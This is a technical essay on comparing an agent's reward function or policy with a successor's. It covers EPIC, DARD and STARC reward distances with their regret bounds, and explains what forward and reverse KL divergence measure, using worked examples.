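Suppose that A and B are the only options, and that we know only that u0 favours A and u1 favours B. Swapping the names of both the functions and the options leaves the problem unchanged. A rule that uses only this information and ignores names must therefore rank A and B equally. To favour either option, the rule needs another input, such as strength of preference, a status quo or a third party's values.

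Equal-weight sums with range or variance normalisation are neutral in form, because they apply the same calculation to the earlier and later functions. However, the choice of which options to include can determine the result. Unanimity is also neutral in form and needs no common scale, but the status quo and the choice of which functions have a veto can determine its result. Real-time reward treats every moment alike but favours values that are easy to satisfy.

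Initial reward and final reward each favour one set of values by definition, and so does de Blanc's translation if we use it to judge a change of values. A privileged function can be independent of both agents and still favour one of them, since it may match that agent's values exactly.

Unanimity settles some cases without favouring the earlier or the later values. Both u0 and u1 prefer B to C, so an agent that would otherwise bring about C can choose B without deciding which values matter more, though it would have to decide that to choose between A and B.

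## Can a symmetric distance between reward functions bound the loss on both sides?

Researchers who evaluate learned reward functions have developed symmetric distances that measure a change of values without assuming that either side's values are right. With the best of these measures, a small distance guarantees that neither side can lose much by its own standard, but a large distance doesn't show which side loses more.

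### Removing shaping and scale

The most familiar numerical distance, called L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two functions' values. Rescaling distorts it, as it distorts simple subtraction. Skalse and colleagues point out that L2 can be small even between functions with opposite preferences. Multiplying u0 by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives (0.001, 0.0009, 0) and (−0.001, −0.0009, 0), which are only 0.0027 apart. But an agent with the negative version would choose C, the worst option by u0.

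Gleave and colleagues therefore standardise both functions before comparing them. Their distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and it begins by removing potential shaping. Write R(s, a, s′) for the reward when action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, and γ for the discount factor. EPIC replaces each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

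where E is an average over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently at random. Suppose that shaping has lowered every reward for leaving s by 5. It has then lowered the average of R(s, A, S′) by 5 as well, so subtracting that average cancels the effect. The term with R(s′, A, S′) does the same for arriving at s′, and the last term removes any constant.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over a sample of transitions and defines their distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores scale, so the distance is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

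Two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour and still be some distance apart. Gleave and colleagues describe a small grid in which two reward functions, with an EPIC distance of 0.27 between them, have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, one of the functions makes a detour worthwhile, because it gives −4 for falling off a cliff.

The distance depends on which transitions are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze, using a reward function that matched the true one except near a "mirage", where it gave more reward than the real goal. Its distance from the true function was 0.017 when the transitions came from random movement and 0.00005 when they came from an expert, since neither spent much time near the mirage. With a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.397. An agent trained on the mirage function scored about −30 by the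 true reward, against about −5 for one trained on the true function. A self-modifying agent that sampled only transitions from its usual behavior could miss a change of this kind.

EPIC also limits regret. Suppose that each transition's probability in the sample, multiplied by some constant K, is at least as large as its probability under either agent's best policy at any time. Gleave and colleagues prove that regret by R, when the agent follows the other function's best policy, is at most

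16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the rewards. The theorem applies to either function, so both regrets approach zero as D does.

The limit can be very loose. With 32 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a uniform sample, K can be as high as 4,096, which makes the multiplier 16K/(1 − γ) about 1.3 million. But no agent in such an environment can lose more than 40 times the largest single-step reward. If most rewards are about as large as the largest one, the theorem gives a tighter limit than this only for distances below about 0.00003.

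### Transitions that can't happen

EPIC evaluates combinations of states whether or not the agent could move between them. This is deliberate, because moves that are impossible in one environment may be possible in another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) explains that this causes problems when the reward functions are learned from data. A home robot never teleports across a room during training, so its learned reward for doing so is likely to be arbitrary.

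Wulfe and colleagues' Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws next states from a model of the environment instead of drawing them independently. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robotic arm, DARD reflected the similarity of learned reward functions better than EPIC did. They designed it for settings where the physics will stay much the same after the comparison.

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD has not been proven to bound regret and still includes some impossible transitions. In their example, three states follow each other in a loop whatever the agent does. Two reward functions give zero reward for every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. All policies are therefore equally good under both functions, yet the DARD distance between them is positive.

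### STARC

Skalse and colleagues offer a recipe for a whole family of distances, which they call STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. It has three steps:

1. Replace each function with a standard version that is the same for all functions differing only by potential shaping or by redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

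Redistribution means moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, swapping rewards of 1 and 0 between those two outcomes doesn't change the ranking of policies. Any change to the reward for an impossible transition also counts as redistribution, because the transition has zero probability.

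One way to carry out the first step is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is drawn from the states that action a can actually lead to, and V(s) is the total reward that some fixed policy would collect from s onwards. In a choice between options with no further consequences, and with random choice as the fixed policy, this simply subtracts the average reward.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies identically.

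### Worst-case regret

STARC distances are designed to track worst-case regret, the largest loss by one function from any switch of policy that the other function approves. For the original agent, as a share of its utility range, this is

W0 = max [EU0(π) − EU0(π′)] / (max EU0 − min EU0), over all π and π′ with EU1(π′) ≥ EU1(π).

W1 is W0 with the two reward functions exchanged. W0 covers the switch from the original's best policy to the successor's best policy, so it is at least as large as regret to the original on the same scale. W0 also covers switches by a partly trained successor whose policy scores higher under u1 than its starting policy but is not yet the best.

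Skalse and colleagues call a distance d between reward functions sound if there is a constant U such that worst-case regret is at most U · d for every pair of functions, so a small distance guarantees low worst-case regret. They call d complete if it meets two conditions. There must be a positive constant L such that worst-case regret is at least L · d for every pair, so low worst-case regret implies a small distance, and d must be zero between any two functions that each give all policies the same value.

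Theorem 1 states that all STARC distances are sound. If two standardised reward functions differ little on every transition, they assign similar total rewards to any policy, so switching policies to raise one total can't lower the other by much. Theorem 2 states that all STARC distances are complete. If two standardised reward functions point in clearly different directions, there are two policies to which one function assigns the same total reward and the other assigns clearly different totals.

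According to Proposition 7, any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC. They are right about the form of the guarantee, but the constant factors can be large, and some STARC distances may be far more informative than others.

EPIC fails both tests. Its theorem compares regret with the overall size of the rewards, rather than with how much the agent could gain or lose in its actual environment. Suppose two home robots have opposite preferences about everything they can do, but both reward functions assign a million to teleporting from the kitchen to the attic, which neither can do. The two functions are almost perfectly correlated across all transitions, so the EPIC distance is close to 0. But each robot's best policy is the worst possible by the other's reward function,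 so worst-case regret is 1.

To show that EPIC is not complete, Skalse and colleagues use two functions that reward only one action in one state. One function gives a reward of 1 if the action leads to a certain state and a small reward if it leads to another, and the other function swaps these rewards. In any environment, an agent with either function wants only to take that action as often as it can, but the EPIC distance between the functions is greater than zero.

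### How unequal the two losses can be

These theorems also limit the asymmetry between the two sides, although Skalse and colleagues do not draw this consequence. Assume that neither agent is indifferent between all policies. Because d is the same in both directions, soundness and completeness give

L · d ≤ W0 ≤ U · d and L · d ≤ W1 ≤ U · d.

So if d is positive, neither worst-case regret can be more than U/L times the other. The theorems do not give the size of U/L, which depends on the environment and on the distance chosen.

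For a single choice between options, we scale both functions to run from 0 to 1 and define d as the largest value of u0 − u1 minus the smallest. The loss from any switch, measured by u0, is the loss measured by u0 − u1 plus the loss measured by u1. If the agent with u1 approves the switch, the loss measured by u1 is zero or negative, so the loss measured by u0 is at most d, and U equals 1.

To find the lower limit, we start with a switch between the two options where u0 − u1 is highest and lowest. We then combine it with a switch between the best and worst options of one of the functions, in proportions that leave the value under u1 unchanged. This at most halves the loss under u0, so L = 1/2. Neither worst-case regret can therefore be more than twice the other.

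Some pairs reach this limit. Let v assign the options E, F, G and H the values 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and let w assign them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The distance between v and w is 1. Switching from E to F loses 0.5 under v and nothing under w, and no switch acceptable under w loses more than 0.5 under v. Switching from F to G loses nothing under v and 1 under w. The worst-case regrets are therefore 0.5 under v and 1 under w.

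No such limit applies to the regret between optimal policies, where the earlier example with u0 = (1, 1 − e, 0) produced a ratio of 1/e. Completeness guarantees only that some approved switch causes a loss, and the successor may not make that switch when it has better options.

### The three-option example

Subtracting the average from u0 gives (0.37, 0.27, −0.63), and dividing by the L2 size of the result, which is 0.78, gives (0.47, 0.34, −0.81). The standardised versions of u1 and u2 contain the same numbers in shifted positions. All three lie on a circle, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a correlation of −0.5 and is at a distance of 0.866. (This is half the L2 distance, as in EPIC, so that opposite functions are at distance 1.)

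The table compares this distance with the losses for three possible changes. The last change leaves A as the favourite but reverses the order of B and C.

| Change | Distance | Worst-case regret, each side | Regret to the original | Regret to the successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 to u1 | 0.866 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| u0 to u2 | 0.866 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| u0 to (1, 0, 0.9) | 0.817 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

The original agent loses ten times as much from becoming an agent with u2 as from becoming an agent with u1, but the distance is the same in both cases. If 0.9 were replaced throughout u0 and u1 with any other number x between 0 and 1, the two would still be 120 degrees apart. The original agent's regret would be 1 − x, so it could take any value between 0 and 1 while the distance stayed at 0.866.

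In the change to u1, W0 is 1 because the agent with u1 would approve a switch from A to C. But that agent prefers B to C, so the original agent loses 1 only if the successor chooses badly or B becomes unavailable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

The last row shows the advantage of a strong definition. At present both agents choose A, so neither would lose anything, but the distance is nearly as large as in the other rows. The worst-case regret of 0.99 comes from choosing C instead of a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B. Both are worth 0.9 under the new function, but under u0 the gamble is worth 0.99 and C is worth 0.

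A small distance is therefore more useful to the agent than a large one. If a proposed function is 0.05 from the agent's own, using the distance for which U is 1, neither the agent nor its successor can lose more than 5% of its range in this choice. A distance of 0.866 on the other scale could mean a regret of either 0.1 or 1 for the original.

### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Nearly all pairs of random reward functions are about equally far apart, so they also created functions at intervals between the members of each pair. They calculated how closely each measure correlated with regret. The table shows the results for measures that use the L2 distance, with and without dividing by size.

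| Standardisation | Correlation with regret | Correlation without dividing by size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.304 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.122 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.125 |
| STARC, using V as above | 0.856 | 0.146 |

Removing shaping helps only if the reward functions are also put on a common scale. The choice of numerical distance matters too. Using the sum of absolute differences instead of L2 raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and one unsuitable combination lowered EPIC's to 0.052.

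This experiment doesn't test the theorems directly, because it measured regret only between optimal policies. It also averaged the regrets of the two sides. For u0 and u1 the average is 0.55, the same as if each side lost 0.55. A high correlation with this average is good evidence that a distance tracks the overall disagreement between two functions, but it doesn't show how the loss is divided.

### What the distances require

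STARC distances depend on what the agent's actions lead to. In the three-option example, if A becomes unavailable, u0 and u1 rank the remaining options identically and the distance falls to 0, but if B becomes unavailable instead, they rank the remaining options in opposite order and the distance rises to 1. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because an agent can estimate the distance by sampling and can use the environment it will operate in. But a self-modifying agent may not know what its successor will be able to do.

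Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between reward functions can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment, because in some environments the agent's actions make no difference.

Samples may also be incomplete. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, although an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The paper's own distance, SRRD, adds further averages to EPIC's first step so that missing transitions distort the result less. In tests that included the video game StarCraft II and medical data, SRRD was better at telling apart the reward functions of different agents. The paper also criticises STARC's use of V, because calculating V can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison is supposed to avoid.

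The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues also estimated a STARC distance for a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, where the theorems don't strictly apply. The estimates put four alternative reward functions in the expected order of distance from the original. However, the estimate was 0.90 for a version that differed from the original only by potential shaping, even though the true distance was 0. The estimate for the exact opposite of the original was 1.71. Sampling noise probably caused the error, since the method adds up absolute differences and so counts all noise as distance. Such estimates can rank proposed changes, but an agent couldn't safely use them to calculate a maximum loss.

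Both functions must also be defined on the same states and actions. An agent that has replaced its model of the world, like de Blanc's agent in the corridor, has to translate its old reward function before it can measure the distance.

Finally, computing such a distance requires knowing both reward functions. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances for cases where data with the true rewards are available. An agent that can read its own code may know both functions, but an outside observer usually has to infer them from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) study how such inferences go wrong in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and any simple model of how preferences produce behaviour will be partly false. An observer might therefore measure a large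 distance between two inferred functions when the agent's values have barely changed.

Some researchers have dropped the requirement of symmetry. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses premetrics, which need only be zero between a function and itself, because some useful measures of dissimilarity are not metrics. Gleave and colleagues tested a premetric as an alternative to EPIC. It takes the smallest distance between R2 and any function equivalent to R1, then divides it by the corresponding distance when R1 is replaced by a function that is zero everywhere. Swapping R1 and R2 can change the result, but the definition does not refer to policies or losses, so the direction with the larger value need not be the one with the larger loss.

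## What do the two directions of KL divergence measure when a policy changes?

Computing the distances between reward functions requires access to both functions. An observer who sees only what the agents do can compare their policies instead, usually with KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. KL divergence generally gives a different number in each direction. Under certain assumptions, one number is proportional to the original agent's regret and the other to the successor's.

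### Predicting one agent with a model of another

Suppose someone predicts an agent's choice by giving each option o a probability q(o). The log-loss of the prediction is −log q(o) for the option the agent actually picks. It is zero if the prediction was certain and correct, and it grows as q(o) falls. If the agent really chooses with probabilities p, the best prediction is p itself. KL divergence is the extra average loss from predicting with q instead:

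KL(p || q) = Σ p(o) · [−log q(o)] − Σ p(o) · [−log p(o)] = Σ p(o) · log(p(o)/q(o)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is never negative, and is zero only if p and q are the same.

Forward KL here means KL(original || successor), the extra loss of someone who watches the original agent but predicts with the successor's policy. Reverse KL means KL(successor || original), the extra loss of someone who learned to predict the original and hasn't noticed that a successor replaced it.

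KL divergence averages the log ratio of two policies' action probabilities, weighted by how often the first policy takes each action, so an action that the first policy rarely takes has little influence. Forward KL puts the original policy first, so it is large when the successor abandons something the original often did. Reverse KL puts the successor first, so it is large when the successor often does something the original almost never did. For example, suppose an agent divides its time equally between two tasks, and its successor spends 99.9% of its time on the first. Forward KL is 2.76 nats and reverse KL is 0.69 nats. If the change went the other way, the two values would swap.

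### Infinite values

If the successor drops the second task completely, reverse KL is still 0.69, but forward KL is infinite. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, explains that a term p · log(p/q) grows without limit as q approaches zero while p stays positive, but is zero when p is zero. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that KL divergence is infinite whenever the first policy sometimes does something that the second never does.

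If a successor takes an action the original policy never takes, the reverse KL is infinite, even if the successor takes it only once in a million choices and the action is harmless or an improvement.

Reverse KL rises surprisingly little when an agent drops old behaviour. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, considers a system that mixes several separate kinds of output and a successor that produces only one of them, with the same relative probabilities within that kind as before. Reverse KL is then −log w, where w is the share of that kind in the original mixture. An agent that gives up nine of ten equally common habits therefore has a reverse KL of log 10, about 2.3 nats, and an infinite forward KL.

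In the three-option example, an original that always picks A and a successor that always picks B have infinite KL in both directions. The same is true of any two agents that always make different choices, so KL cannot rank changes between fully deterministic agents. KL can also be hard to use with nearly deterministic agents. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment in which a learning agent received a KL penalty for departing from a policy based on demonstrations. As the researchers reduced that policy's variance toward zero while keeping its average action fixed, the KL terms grew very large and learning became unstable.

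### Covering and seeking

The two directions also favour different compromises when the successor can't copy the original exactly. Suppose the original driver steers around an obstacle to the left or right equally often, and almost never drives straight on. The successor must either choose evenly among left, right and straight on, or go left nearly always.

| Policy | Left | Straight on | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
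|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Even successor | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Left-hand successor | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the even successor, which still does everything the original did but hits the obstacle a third of the time. Reverse KL favours the left-hand successor, which no longer does one of the things the original did but has not picked up any bad behaviour. A peak in a probability distribution is called a mode, so researchers call fitting by forward KL mode-covering and fitting by reverse KL mode-seeking. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives "inclusive" and "exclusive" as alternative names.

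The contrast depends on the successor's limitations, because a successor that can copy the original exactly can make both directions zero. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), about training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", warns that forward KL may spread the student's choices too widely if the student has limited capacity.

The two directions also need different data. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), minimising forward KL from a set of demonstrations is the same as supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the demonstrated answers, while minimising reverse KL also requires answers from the model itself. Similarly, a self-modifying agent could estimate forward KL from records of its own past choices if it can calculate the probability that the successor would make each one. To estimate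 reverse KL, it would have to run or simulate the successor before deciding whether to become it.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the intuition about mode covering and mode seeking need not hold when an agent maximises reward with a KL penalty for leaving its old policy. The agent's best policy then depends on the rewards and the strength of the penalty as well as the direction of the KL, because the agent is no longer trying to copy the old policy.

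### Conflicting uses of "forward" and "reverse"

Papers define "forward" and "reverse" KL relative to a reference distribution, but they don't all put the reference in the same position. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), on training language models to reason about mathematics, uses an earlier policy as the reference and calls KL(reference || policy) forward, which matches the usage here. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) uses the opposite convention and calls KL(policy || reference) forward.

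A third usage is easier to misread. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn by moving towards a target policy, and defines forward KL as KL(target || policy), so the reference is the policy the agent is supposed to become. If the policy in training is the original and the target is the successor, this forward KL is KL(successor || original), which is reverse KL as defined here. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the reference is a rough stand-in constructed from the current policy, rather than an old policy or a goal.

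It is safer to check which policy comes first in the formula, because that policy does the averaging.

### Reverse KL as the original agent's regret

So far KL divergence has only compared behaviour. To connect it with utility, we need an assumption about how each agent's behaviour depends on its values. A soft-optimal policy maximises expected utility plus a bonus τ · H, where τ is a positive number called the temperature and H = −Σ π(o) · log π(o) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random it is. For a single choice, the soft-optimal policy by u0 is

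π0(o) = e^(u0(o)/τ) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^(u0(o)/τ) over all options.

This is Cross and colleagues' optimiser with equal prior probabilities and optimising power 1/τ. The agent chooses almost at random when the temperature is high and nearly always picks its favourite option when it is low. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the more general form for an agent with a KL penalty for deviating from a reference policy. If the reference policy gives every option the same probability, the penalty is equivalent to the entropy bonus, up to a constant.

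Call expected utility plus the entropy bonus the soft value. By u0, the soft value of any policy π is

S0(π) = Σ π(o) · [u0(o) − τ · log π(o)].

Taking logarithms of the formula for π0 gives u0(o) = τ · log π0(o) + τ · log Z. If we substitute this into the soft value, we get

S0(π) = τ · log Z − τ · KL(π || π0).

The KL term is zero when π is π0, so τ · log Z is the soft value of π0 itself. With the successor's policy π1 in place of π, this becomes

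S0(π0) − S0(π1) = τ · KL(π1 || π0).

The left-hand side is the entropy-regularised regret, or soft regret, to the original agent, and the right-hand side is the temperature times reverse KL. This holds even if the successor isn't soft-optimal, because the proof uses only the formula for π0.

O'Donoghue (2022), in *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value*, proves the corresponding result for agents that act over many steps:

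Soft regret to the original = τ/(1 − γ) × average reverse KL.

The average is over the states that the successor visits, with later visits discounted by γ. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for a temperature of 1. Let V(s) be the best soft value the original could get from state s onwards. At each step, the successor's reward plus its entropy bonus is on average V(s) − γV(s′) − τ · KL, where s′ is the next state. When we add up the discounted steps, the −γV(s′) from each step cancels the discounted V(s′) from the next. This leaves V at the starting state minus τ times the discounted sum of the KL terms. The discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives the factor in front of the average.

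Likewise, if the successor is soft-optimal for u1, its soft regret from following the original's policy is τ/(1 − γ) times the forward KL averaged over the states the original visits. Forward KL therefore measures the loss to the successor, while reverse KL measures the loss to the original.

In a single choice with π0 as the target, KL(policy || target), which Chan and colleagues call reverse KL, is proportional to soft regret, so reducing it always reduces soft regret. KL(target || policy), which they call forward KL, has no such link. This explains their proofs that reverse KL has stronger guarantees of improvement and that reducing forward KL can make a policy worse. For example, at temperature 0.1, π0 chooses A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.731, 0.269 and 0.00003. Replacing the policy (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005) with (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) reduces forward KL from 1.46 to 0.36, because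 the new policy chooses B more often. But it also chooses C 30% of the time, and soft regret measured by u0 rises from 0.03 to 0.25.

### The asymmetry depends on the bonus

O'Donoghue's main theorem also covers other kinds of bonus for randomness. Each bonus has its own Bregman divergence, which measures the gap between a convex function and a straight-line approximation to it. For entropy, this is the KL divergence. Regret equals the average divergence divided by 1 − γ if the best policy gives every action a positive probability, and is at least that large otherwise.

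Suppose each agent's objective instead subtracts τ/2 times the sum of its squared probabilities, which also rewards spreading choices out. The divergence is then τ/2 times the sum of squared differences between the policies, which is symmetric. At a temperature of 2, agents with u0 and u1 both give all three options a positive probability, and each side's regret is 0.455, so the two regrets can be equal even for utility functions as lopsided as these. At low temperatures, the agents stop choosing some options. Only the inequality then applies, and the two regrets can differ.

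### The three-option example

With the entropy bonus and a temperature of 0.1, the policies are:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.00003 |
| π1 | 0.00003 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

Because u0 and u1 contain the same three numbers, Z is the same for both, so log(π1/π0) is (u1 − u0)/τ. For A, B and C this gives −10, 1 and 9. Averaged over the successor's choices, that is

Reverse KL = 0.00003 × (−10) + 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 9 = 3.15 nats.

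Forward KL reverses the signs and averages over the original's choices:

Forward KL = 0.731 × 10 + 0.269 × (−1) + 0.00003 × (−9) = 7.04 nats.

Someone who had learned to predict the original as well as possible would have an average log-loss of 0.58 nats. If they kept making the same predictions after the change, their average loss would rise to 3.73 nats. Most of the increase comes from C, which the successor picks 27% of the time and the original almost never picked.

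Multiplying each KL divergence by the temperature gives a soft regret of 0.315 for the original and 0.704 for the successor. These are also the differences in expected utility between the two policies, because π0 and π1 have the same entropy. The next table shows the results at other temperatures.

| Temperature | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Soft regret to the original | Soft regret to the successor |
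|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.240 | 0.255 |
| 0.1 | 3.15 | 7.04 | 0.315 | 0.704 |
| 0.05 | 3.91 | 17.4 | 0.195 | 0.869 |
| 0.02 | 5.27 | 49.6 | 0.105 | 0.993 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 100 | 0.100 | 1.000 |

As the temperature falls, both KL divergences grow without limit, but the soft regrets approach the ordinary regrets of 0.1 and 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the original's loss is still three times its ordinary regret, because its successor often picks C by mistake.

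At the other extreme, when all choices are almost equally likely, the two directions nearly agree. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) finds that when a student imitates a teacher of this kind, the reverse direction becomes equivalent to the forward one in the limit. Soft-optimal agents at high temperatures also choose almost uniformly, whatever they value.

The convergence to ordinary regret is fast. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that the utility an agent loses through its own randomness shrinks exponentially in 1/τ. Earlier results guaranteed only that the loss was at most proportional to τ. In the example, at a temperature of 0.01, the older kind of bound is 0.011, but the actual loss is about 0.000005.

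Their analysis also gives a rule for ties. As the temperature falls to zero, a soft-optimal policy approaches the most random of the best policies (in a generalised sense when the agent acts over many steps). A successor with utilities (0, 1, 1) would therefore choose B and C equally often, giving the original a regret of 0.55, halfway between its regrets for a successor that always picked B and one that always picked C.

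### What soft regret adds to ordinary regret

Soft regret includes a loss of entropy, which may or may not matter. Suppose the successor always picks A. Its expected utility under u0 is 1, compared with 0.973 for the original. But the reverse KL is 0.313 nats, so at a temperature of 0.1 the successor's soft regret is 0.031. This is the entropy bonus it lost, worth 0.058, minus the 0.027 it gained in utility.

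This loss is real if the original agent chose randomly because it wanted variety. If its choices were random only because it was a poor optimiser, a successor that made the same choice without mistakes would be an improvement, and soft regret would wrongly count it as a loss. Brekelmans and colleagues show that maximising a reward with a KL penalty amounts to hedging against an imagined adversary who can change the reward function within limits, so an agent unsure of its reward might also want to keep some of its randomness.

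### Where the identity fails

The result for the original depends on π0 being soft-optimal for u0. As with ordinary optimality, any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward function. Reverse KL is therefore always a soft regret under some reward function, but that function may not be the agent's own.

Suppose the original agent has u0 but is clumsy, and chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Someone who assumes the agent is soft-optimal at temperature 0.1 would treat its accidents as evidence that it doesn't mind C very much, and would infer that A is only 0.26 better than C, when the true gap is 1. Reverse KL from this policy to π1 is 1.24 nats, which suggests a loss of 0.124, but the successor's soft value under u0 is still 0.315 below the best possible.

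Another problem is that we cannot infer the temperature and the scale of the utilities separately from behaviour. An agent with utilities (1, 0.9, 0) at temperature 0.1 behaves exactly like one with utilities (10, 9, 0) at temperature 1. In a single choice, we can avoid this problem by measuring the loss as a share of the original's utility range. The range divided by the temperature is log(π0(A)/π0(C)), which is 10 here, so the share is 3.15/10 = 0.315, and we don't need to estimate the temperature separately. But we do need the probability of C, which would take an observer a long time to estimate because the original picks C only about once in 30,000 choices.

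When an agent acts over many steps, its behaviour also leaves its reward function uncertain. Tran and colleagues show that many reward functions, differing by potential shaping, lead to the same soft-optimal policy. This uncertainty doesn't affect regret in the environment where the behaviour occurred, because shaping doesn't change the differences in value between policies. But which functions share a policy depends on how the environment works. If the environment changes, functions that once produced the same policy can produce different ones, and the KL divergence from the old environment doesn't determine regret in the new one.

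Tran and colleagues select one function from the family by assuming that they know each state's average reward under a fixed rule for choosing actions. They tested their method in a simulated recommender system by making each user's favourite topic appear less often. A model that only copied past behaviour was competitive before the change but did worse as the topic became rarer. A planner that used the recovered reward functions to work out new behaviour gave the best results throughout.

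### KL divergence and stakes

For a perfectly soft-optimal agent, KL divergence reflects how much value is at stake. If an outcome is 1,000 units worse than the others and the temperature is 0.1, the agent causes it with probability around e^(−10,000). A successor that causes it once in a thousand choices has a reverse KL of about 10 nats, and multiplying that by the temperature gives the correct expected loss of about 1 unit.

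Real agents don't have such finely graded probabilities. Suppose the original causes the disaster once in a million choices, through error or noise, and the successor once in a thousand. Reverse KL is then about 0.006 nats and forward KL about 0.001. Both values would be the same if the rare action were harmless, because KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of the actions.

A harmless change can produce a much larger KL divergence. Suppose an assistant's answers contain 20 places where either of two synonyms would do. The original uses the first synonym 90% of the time, and the successor uses it 10% of the time. If the choices are independent, each place contributes 1.76 nats in either direction, for a total of 35, though the meaning hasn't changed. That total is about 6,000 times the reverse KL of the new risk of disaster.

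The total KL divergence also grows with the length of the text. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves a similar result for a KL penalty summed over every position in a model's written reasoning. If the model changes its behavior at a constant fraction of positions, the penalty is at least proportional to the length.

Even if neither agent is soft-optimal, a small KL divergence in either direction limits how much the two policies can differ. By Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* uses to limit how far a policy can neglect any one output, the probability of any event differs between the two policies by at most √(KL/2). In a single choice, replacing the original agent's policy therefore lowers its expected utility by at most √(KL/2) of its utility range. With a KL of 0.02 nats, the limit is 10%.

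But if the range includes a disaster, 10% of it may be far more than everything the agent normally gains or loses. In the disaster example, a reverse KL of 0.006 guarantees only that the probability of disaster rose by at most about 5 percentage points, while the actual increase was 0.1 percentage points. In the three-option example, where reverse KL is 3.15, the limit is above 100%, so it rules nothing out.

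### Symmetric substitutes

Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the two directions, and Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each policy with the average of the two. With m = (π0 + π1)/2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS = ½ · KL(π0 || m) + ½ · KL(π1 || m).

The table gives all four divergences, in nats, for the three changes considered in the previous section, at a temperature of 0.1.

| Change | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jeffreys | Jensen–Shannon |
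|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 to u1 | 3.15 | 7.04 | 10.19 | 0.40 |
| u0 to u2 | 7.04 | 3.15 | 10.19 | 0.40 |
| u0 to (1, 0, 0.9) | 2.42 | 2.42 | 4.84 | 0.19 |

If both agents are soft-optimal at the same temperature, Jeffreys divergence times the temperature is the sum of their soft regrets in a single choice. For the change to u1, this sum is 1.02, and it approaches 1.1 as the temperature falls. The sum is a reasonable measure of total disagreement, but it weights a unit of u0 and a unit of u1 equally. If the temperatures differ, we must multiply each KL divergence by the temperature of the agent whose regret it measures before adding them.

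Jeffreys divergence is infinite if either direction of KL divergence is. It also violates the triangle inequality. Suppose an agent's probability of taking an action changes from 0.5 to 0.9, and later to 0.99. The two steps have Jeffreys divergences of 0.88 and 0.22, but the divergence from start to finish is 2.25.

Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, because the average of the two policies gives each action at least half the probability that either policy gives it. Like KL divergence, it can violate the triangle inequality, but its square root is a metric on policies.

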